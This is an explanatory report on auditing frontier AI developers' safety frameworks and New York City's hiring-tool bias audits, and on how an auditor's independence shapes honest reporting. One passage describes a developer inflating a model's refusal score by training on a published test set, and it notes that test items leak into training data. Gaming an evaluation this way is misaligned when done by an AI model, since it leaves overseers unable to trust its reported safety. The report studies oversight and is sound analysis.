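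The fourth premise is hard to deny, and the law gives companies a reason to act on it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Better auditing strengthens this incentive because it makes companies more likely to be penalized for breaking a precise promise. Companies also have reasons to promise more, such as reassuring customers, and it is unclear which incentive is stronger.

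Even so, only the first half of the conclusion follows. If a developer has a demanding framework and secretly ignores half of it, the public is in danger, and an audit against that framework could expose the problem. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether the company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. A developer that fully follows a weak framework would pass the first and fail the second. A compliance audit is therefore worth having when something else keeps the framework strong.

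### Keeping the framework strong

Comparing developers' frameworks is one way to press for stronger ones. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, so developers could write much stronger frameworks using only commitments that already exist.

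The researchers scored what companies promise and did not try to measure their conduct. Their ranking also depends on judgement. They placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, put DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But anyone can read the quotations and reasons behind each score. Our imaginary developer would do badly on almost any version of the exercise, though a bad score might not make it improve.

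Legislators can set minimum contents for a developer's framework. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a framework in California must explain how the developer assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, protects its systems and governs itself. In Illinois, a framework without thresholds for dangerous abilities would break the law even if the company followed it faithfully.

But a company can cover every topic and still set a lenient threshold, because it chooses the threshold that it must state. Every developer that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical, describing what SB 53 provides as merely "disclosure of intent". Legislators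 could write the thresholds themselves, but they might set the wrong ones for a technology that changes every few months. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California faces as it implements the law.

The auditor could also look beyond the framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and then judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. If other developers have outside biologists test their models, our imaginary developer would have to explain why it does not. This is the best answer to the weak-framework case, but the best practice of a young industry may be poor, as the 54% ceiling suggests. Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure acceptable risk relative to their competitors, so if one company weakened its practices,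 the standard for others could fall. An auditor's opinion on adequacy is also easier to dispute in court than a finding that a company skipped a promised test.

Vague promises are easier to audit once someone turns them into specific checks. Homewood and colleagues take the objective of keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. They break this objective into controls, such as assigning two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and meeting after each new release. The auditor then tests a random selection of controls and records any failures. This is much more exact than asking whether the company "keeps its safety case accurate", but all the controls could be in place while the safety case is wrong. If the company designs the controls, it can also choose ones that require less than it promised.

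### When the framework changes

A company can also change its framework after the conduct in question but before the audit. Suppose a company's framework promises in January to test every model. The company skips a test in May, then changes the promise in June to testing "where appropriate". An auditor who arrives in December and reads only the current text may find no breach.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how visible such changes are. It compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers and checked whether each material change to a commitment appeared in the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Across the eight scored revisions that came with an account, the accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes. On a lenient reading, which credits accounts for naming the general type of commitment that changed, the figure was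 30%.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. Google DeepMind's definition of a threshold for AI-accelerated research once included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The company later removed both the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

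Some of these changes may have been sensible, and Zhu does not infer an intention to hide them. Language models did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu. The models disagreed most about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% figure is less reliable than the finding that most changes weakened commitments.

California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, and the EU code of practice requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. Zhu proposes that developers instead list every material change and its direction. An auditor can reduce the problem without a new law by obtaining every version of the framework and judging each decision against the version in force when it was made.

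### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

A standard written by outsiders would stop the company from setting its own test. The leading one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. Its main clauses run from leadership and planning to performance evaluation and improvement, and an annex lists reference controls (*CEDAR-42001*, 2026). The organisation must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, its impact on them.

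Certification is voluntary. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues a certificate that typically lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Under the standard, how much risk is unacceptable depends on contracts, laws and circumstances, so a certified vendor could still sell a biased hiring tool.

ISO/IEC 42001 therefore settles who writes the criterion, but the criterion still concerns procedures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that it does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act either. European standards bodies are drafting separate standards for that purpose, some adapted from ISO texts, so a certified company will have done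 much of the work toward compliance without gaining the legal presumption that it complies.

Certifiers must also meet a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, covering conflicts of interest, auditor competence, audit length, remote auditing, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), links the specific competence criteria to the newness of this certification market. A company that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a separate product scheme, though that scheme can reuse the management-system certificate to avoid duplicate testing.

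Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin. The earliest certificates probably predate the rules for certifiers. An employer choosing among dozens of AI vendors can still reasonably use certificates to exclude those with no risk process at all, but a certificate would be a poor reason to skip testing the tool.

### Whether a test measures the right thing

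Auditors who test the tool also face the problem of construct validity, which is whether the test measures what matters. A multiple-choice virology exam, for instance, is a doubtful measure of whether a chatbot can help a novice make a weapon. A model might do well by recalling textbooks but be useless when an experiment goes wrong. Another could lose marks on material it has learned because it gives its answers in the wrong format.

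*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. Convergent validity means different tests of the same ability give broadly similar results. Discriminant validity means the results of those tests correlate more strongly with one another than with results from tests of something else. If scores on the virology exam correlate as strongly with reading comprehension scores as with scores on other biology tests, the exam is probably measuring general ability.

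Many existing tests are poorly validated. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators intended. Of the definitions given for what was being measured, 47.8% were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Just 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These were research benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, and an auditor might design something better. But an auditor who uses an existing benchmark inherits its faults, which become harder to fix if legislators write the benchmark into a rule.

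Even a valid test can stop working once companies know they have to pass it. Suppose a regulator publishes 500 dangerous requests and requires a model to refuse 95% of them. A developer's model refuses 80%, so the developer adds the 500 requests to its training data, and the model then refuses 99%. When an auditor rewords the requests, the model refuses 82%. The developer hasn't lied, but the published test is now a very poor guide to how the model will treat real requests. This can even happen by accident, because published test questions often end up in training data.

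Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics instead of validating those the company selected, and that they protect the criteria against gaming. A regulator could publish the rule while the auditor keeps the test questions secret and replaces them regularly. A company that fails a secret test can't easily check whether the test was sound, so it needs some way to challenge the result. Replacing the questions also makes scores from different years harder to compare. Companies can game procedural requirements too, for example by holding a required meeting after they have already made the decision.

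### Which promises companies have kept

Researchers have tried to check companies' promises from the outside. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public disclosures up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

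The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the numerical values someone would need to copy a model.

The zeros for these eleven companies mean that the researchers did not find enough public proof. The companies may still protect their models, and may have good security reasons to publish little. A point does not prove much either, because the evidence for it came from the company. Some commitments were also a poor fit for the companies that made them. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they developed no models that produced either.

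Public evidence is most conclusive when a developer promised to publish something, because outsiders can see whether it was published. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although the company had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders can also read a framework, compare its versions and test a released product.

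Outside assessors can't see whether a company ran the tests it promised on a model that only its staff use, or whether a manager overruled the safety team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. A careful company that publishes little can therefore score below one that describes its practices well but does little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without an independent audit.

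## Who falls under the duty: New York City's hiring-tool audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to audit the software they use to screen job applicants. This is the best-documented attempt to impose AI audits on deployers, but few employers have published an audit. Nobody knows how many of the rest broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The answer depends on how heavily its recruiters rely on the software's score. Illinois mostly avoids this problem because it defines frontier developers by computing power and revenue.

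### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires employers and employment agencies that use hiring software, which it calls an "automated employment decision tool", to have a yearly bias audit, a public summary and a notice to candidates. The notice goes to candidates who live in the city and must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

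The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the duty falls on the employer, but the vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use. Local Law 144 does not bar an employer from using a tool after a bad audit result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

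### How the rules narrowed "substantially assist"

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", but the Council did not define "substantially". After two rounds of public comments, the department supplied a definition in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). It covers an employer that does any of three things:

1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
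2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose two banks buy the same scoring tool. Bank A gives the score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. Bank B gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Only Bank A needs an audit, although a poor score could keep a candidate from getting the job at either bank. Even a bank that weighted all three equally would not need one, because the score has to outweigh every other criterion.

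Recruiters may also not follow these weights in practice. A recruiter at Bank B who faces 2,000 applications might sort them by score and read only the top 100. The score alone would then eliminate 1,900 people, so the law would cover Bank B whatever its written policy says. An outsider would have no way of knowing that the recruiter had done this.

The duty also begins only when someone applies for a specific position, so it does not cover software that searches a résumé database for people to invite to apply. The job must normally be tied to an office in the city. Because the Council had written "substantially" into the law, DCWP had to define the term, but the definition it chose depends on facts only the employer can see.

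### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in one of these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool advances 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 140 of 500 Black applicants (invented figures). The rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is

0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70.

The auditor must calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. The tool in the example would have reached 0.8 if it had advanced 160 Black applicants instead of 140.

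A ratio of 0.70 does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* argues that bias can't be assessed without asking whether the scores are valid, and predicts "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results". The ratio also does not compare the tool with human recruiters. If the employer's staff used to advance Black applicants at a ratio of 0.60, the tool is an improvement, but the audit would not show it. Because the required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, an employer could pass with a tool that rejects everyone over 50.

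When a tool gives each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can miss bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, in which case an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

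Pooling data can also hide a problem. The rules let employers that use the same tool share an audit if each has contributed its own records. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine each select 40 men and 40 women, and the tenth selects 40 men and 20 women. The tenth employer's ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.50, but all ten can publish the pooled ratio of 0.38 ÷ 0.40 = 0.95.

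Auditors may not guess the race or sex of people who did not state it, so they leave those people out of the ratios and report how many there were. They may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable because one person can shift a small group's rate a lot. One of DCWP's worked examples includes groups of four applicants, where one person's score moves the rate by 25 percentage points. But the rule is most likely to hide results for the smallest minorities.

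*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out a more basic gap in the rules, which do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

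About 5% of the sample had published an audit, but the other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no report on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it chose not to publish, or that it published somewhere hard to find. Employers may also send notices by email or post, which the students would not have seen because they never applied for a job.

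Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, a state in which a missing audit report does not show whether a company broke the law or was outside it. A little arithmetic shows how serious the problem is. If no employer publishes an audit unnecessarily, then

share that publishes = share the law covers × share of covered employers that publish.

The students measured only the share of employers that published audits, which was about 5%. They would get the same figure if the law covered 5% of employers and all of them published, or if it covered 50% and only one in ten published. Compliance among covered employers could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and searching more websites would not narrow the range.

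Asking employers did little to show which of them the law covered. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. Another said that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city, an effect of the law that no published audit would record. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, so it may also be wrong to assume that employers publish audits only when the law requires them.

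The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it was not typical of the whole job market. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began, and a later one might well have found more reports. But the design of the law would have caused the same difficulty.

### The audits that employers keep to themselves

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in the published audits were below 0.8, which seems mostly reassuring. The ratios came from 13 distinct reports with about 30 each, however, so the nine low ones could be spread over several tools. The auditors had also used the 2% rule to leave out a fifth of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

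Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that New York City's law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

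These are impressions from a small number of people, some of whom sell audits, but they fit employers' incentives. An employer that ignores the law risks at most about $547,000 a year per violation, if the city fines it $1,500 for every day of use, and in practice far less because the city seldom checks. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost much more. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began. The employer did not answer when they asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

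Later studies examined the audits themselves more closely. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reviewed audits while building compliance software for the audit firm Eticas, and raised concerns about how reliable the data are and which groups the figures include. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the published audits for a comprehensive analysis. Such studies can show how good the published audits are, but they cannot cover audits that employers withheld.

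### The Comptroller's audit of the city

DCWP has mostly waited for complaints. It asks complainants for the tool's name and type and an explanation of the suspected violation. A candidate who never got a notice is unlikely to know that there was a tool, let alone its name.

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that few complaints had arrived (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga said enforcement was hard because the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, and the city administration that passed the law had given it no new money to build that expertise.

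The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many violations there were.

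The Comptroller also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Nobody has proved these violations, and one company may account for several, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few close calls. DCWP didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both.

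All 32 companies had published an audit, so the Comptroller's 17 findings concern only employers that had published one. Nobody has done a similar check on employers that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak, because a department that waits for complaints and loses most of the calls would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

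### What the city has done since

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

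The research division could do the searching that the department declined to do in 2025, but the rule on "substantially assist" has not changed. As of August 2026, the city's web page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still carried a note that the department "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

### What employers object to

When the law passed, *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*, written by Freedberg, Ray and Paretti for the employment law firm Littler, warned that it would make many hiring tools "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. The final rules removed part of the difficulty by letting an employer with a new tool and no records rely on other employers' data or on test data. The narrow definition also gave many employers a way to avoid the audit.

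A fairer complaint is that the law's scope is uncertain, which helps some employers escape the duty but also makes compliance harder for those that want to comply. DLA Piper calls the question of whether the law covers a tool "highly fact-specific" and encourages employers to work through it with lawyers. Employers that recruit in several states have to do this more than once. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pairs the New York law with changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, which require notices about AI in employment and prohibit its discriminatory use.

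Employers also have a reasonable concern about liability. The city orders them to publish figures that a plaintiff or a federal agency can use against them, and no federal body has offered a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to hold the published audit against the employer. A safe harbour would probably lead employers to publish more audits with unfavourable results, but it would also weaken the position of applicants rejected by a biased tool.

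### Ways to close the gap

Bank B, which gives the tool's score 30% of the weight and publishes nothing, is a useful test of the possible remedies.

A public register could take two forms. Wright and colleagues suggest a common repository where employers file their audits in a consistent format. The students clicked through 19 pages on average looking for an audit report, and a repository would spare job seekers that search and let researchers follow the ratios over time. But Bank B has no audit, so it would file nothing. The other form, a register of systems, would require employers to list every hiring tool, audited or not, including Bank B's. The city would, however, depend on employers to list their tools honestly. It already has this problem with its own agencies, whose use of AI it tracks by asking them to report it. The Comptroller has criticised that practice, according to City &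 State (2026).

The city could instead require employers without an audit to declare that they are not covered. Each year Bank B would have to sign a statement that it uses the tool but is exempt because it gives the score 30% of the weight. An employer that filed neither an audit nor a declaration would be breaking the law, and anyone could see it. This would end null compliance in the strict sense. A declaration might be wrong, but the city would have a specific claim to check. Businesses that use no such software would also have to file, so the city would probably want to exempt small employers.

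Wright and colleagues prefer to change the scope to cover any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result. Bank B would then need an audit, like Bank A, and neither could avoid one by adjusting a percentage. Vendors' customer lists would also become a fairly good guide to who is covered. But the duty would extend to tools that hardly affect anyone's chances. Wright and colleagues also acknowledge that the present rule may give employers a reason to rely less on the score, and the change would remove that reason.

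None of these measures would find an employer that stays silent or lies. To find one, the city has to investigate. It could pick employers at random from those that have published nothing, ask for their software contracts, and watch recruiters use the tools. Suppose it checked 100 such employers and found 20 using a covered tool without an audit. The best estimate for all silent employers would be 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way. If there were 10,000 silent employers, that range would mean 1,200 to 2,800 were breaking the law. A sample of 100 would be enough to give the city its first estimate of this kind.

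Sources disagree about whether DCWP has the power to do this sampling. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no proactive investigatory powers. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's audit found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely uses it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the Comptroller is right, the city could begin sampling without a new law and use the result to choose among the other remedies. A rate of 40% would make a strong case for rewriting the scope, while a rate of 2% would hardly justify requiring a declaration from every employer in New York.

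## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even if New York City found every employer that needs a bias audit, each employer or its vendor would still choose and pay the auditor. Frontier developers will do the same under the Illinois law and the White House accord. An auditor who finds a breach therefore risks losing the client by reporting it. Studies of factories and car inspections suggest that many auditors in this position give the client the result it wants, and that they report more honestly when the client cannot choose them.

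### The conflict of interest

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades an auditor's independence by who controls it. A company that reviews itself gets the lowest grade. An auditor gets the highest grade only if someone other than the auditee appoints and pays it and it has an enforceable right of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms today fall in between, because the auditors are separate organisations but the auditee pays them.

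Even if a company never asks for a false report, an auditor who wants next year's contract can treat a missing test log as a filing mistake, or agree to leave an awkward product out of the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may favour those companies without realising it. Selling other services to the same client adds to the temptation. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

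### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious breach. Hiding it pays if

future fees that the false report protects > chance of detection × sanction.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor expects another $5 million in fees from a developer and would lose all of it by reporting a breach. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $50 million for the expected loss to outweigh the fees, because 10% of $50 million is $5 million. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would lower that threshold to $10 million. But a small firm could not pay a $50 million fine, and the Illinois law sets no penalty for auditors.

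If a regulator picks the auditor by lot each year from a list of five firms, the auditor has a one-in-five chance of getting the developer's next audit whether it reports the breach or hides it. A false report therefore does not protect its future fees. The left-hand side of the inequality falls to zero, and even a small sanction makes honesty the better choice.

In practice the left-hand side would not quite fall to zero. If the developer could still offer the firm $1 million of consulting work, the sanction would have to exceed $10 million. An auditor can also save money by inventing results instead of running the tests, which random assignment does not prevent. The inequality also omits conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when it loses them money, so it measures how strong the temptation is but cannot predict what a particular auditor will do.

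### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state has required yearly audits of factories with a high potential for pollution. A private auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

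On paper, this system had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

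Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 plants in two regions that were eligible for these audits. A control group of 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
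2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

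Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that airborne particles were within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, and in a narrow band just below it at 73%. The back-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in the control group falsely showed compliance.

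In the treatment group, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new terms, so the improvement cannot have come simply from finding more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

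Only the worst polluters responded, probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The treatment auditors' readings jumped relative to the control group's just when accuracy pay began, which hints that it mattered by itself, but the researchers did not randomise that timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor might take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checks it, and back-checks are a weak deterrent while a reputation for leniency still wins clients. So a government that copied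 only the central fund should not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

The new terms also made no significant difference to the share of plants that filed no audit, which was about 30% in a given year. These plants often claimed to be exempt. A Gujarat-style reform would therefore not solve New York's problem with missing audits. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

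### Car inspections in Chile and New York

In Gujarat the researchers took away both the plant's choice of auditor and its control of the payment. Chile's car inspections help separate the effects of choice and payment, because drivers always pay the inspection station but only some can choose between firms. The government decides how many firms may operate in each local market and sets their prices through public tenders. About half of the more than 50 markets have only one firm.

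In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) examined more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The government had let additional firms into 13 markets, so the researchers could compare how the same stations treated the same cars before and after a competitor arrived.

When a competitor arrived, the chance that a car passed its whole inspection at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began rising at least six months before the new station opened, perhaps because existing stations wanted a reputation for being easy. They rose most when a monopoly ended, and further competitors made only a small difference.

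Air pollution in the affected markets rose by about 20%. The government usually added stations because the number of cars was growing, which could also have made the air worse, so the change in pass rates is firmer evidence than the change in pollution. Accidents did not increase, possibly because drivers have their own reasons to repair bad brakes, while most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. Developers similarly have stronger commercial reasons to fix a fault that annoys customers than to fix a danger to strangers.

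An earlier study of New York seemed to show that competition hardly matters. Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Stations with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. But according to Barahona and colleagues, one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from a base of 93%.

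The results probably differ because New York drivers already had many stations to choose from. If most stations are already lenient, one more competitor cannot make them much more lenient. To test this, Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, and found almost no effect there either. Yet emissions readings in Santiago cluster suspiciously just below the legal limits. A small effect from one extra competitor is therefore poor evidence that inspectors are honest.

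Chile's single-firm inspection stations were stricter even though drivers paid them, which suggests that auditees' freedom to switch auditors does more harm than their paying for the audit. Barahona and colleagues recommend that firms compete for the right to be the only inspector in an area. If that is politically impossible, they would assign each driver to a station and either tax switching or let drivers trade assignments.

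### Few auditors, few clients and scarce skills

Frontier AI has far fewer clients than either of these markets, which weakens an ordinary protection against dishonest auditing. An auditor with many clients has a lot to lose if one lie is discovered. Suppose each client is worth $5 million in future fees, the chance of detection is 10%, and an auditor caught lying loses every client. An auditor with 20 clients would risk $100 million, an expected loss of $10 million, which is more than the $5 million it would protect by lying for one client. If the market had only six clients, the number of companies that signed the White House accord, even an auditor with all of them could gain by lying, because its expected loss would be only $3 million.

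Having few auditors might help, because everyone would notice if one were disgraced. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but say recent American history shows that these reasons are not enough without oversight.

Auditors are also scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations specialising in evaluating frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. The non-profit METR had 21 to 50, and the non-profit Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. By that standard, hardly any organisation could audit a frontier developer alone.

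Back-checks would also be harder for AI audits. A college in Gujarat could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment and compare the two numbers. A second AI auditor could rerun a sample of tests or reread a random selection of records, but two competent people might honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Paying auditors for accuracy would work badly for such judgements, because it would reward them for guessing what the back-checker would think.

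AI evaluators often fear losing access to models rather than money. METR, for example, has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). But while access is voluntary, an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid damaging findings. The left-hand side of the inequality should therefore include the value of future access as well as future fees, and paying the auditor from another source does not remove the value of access.

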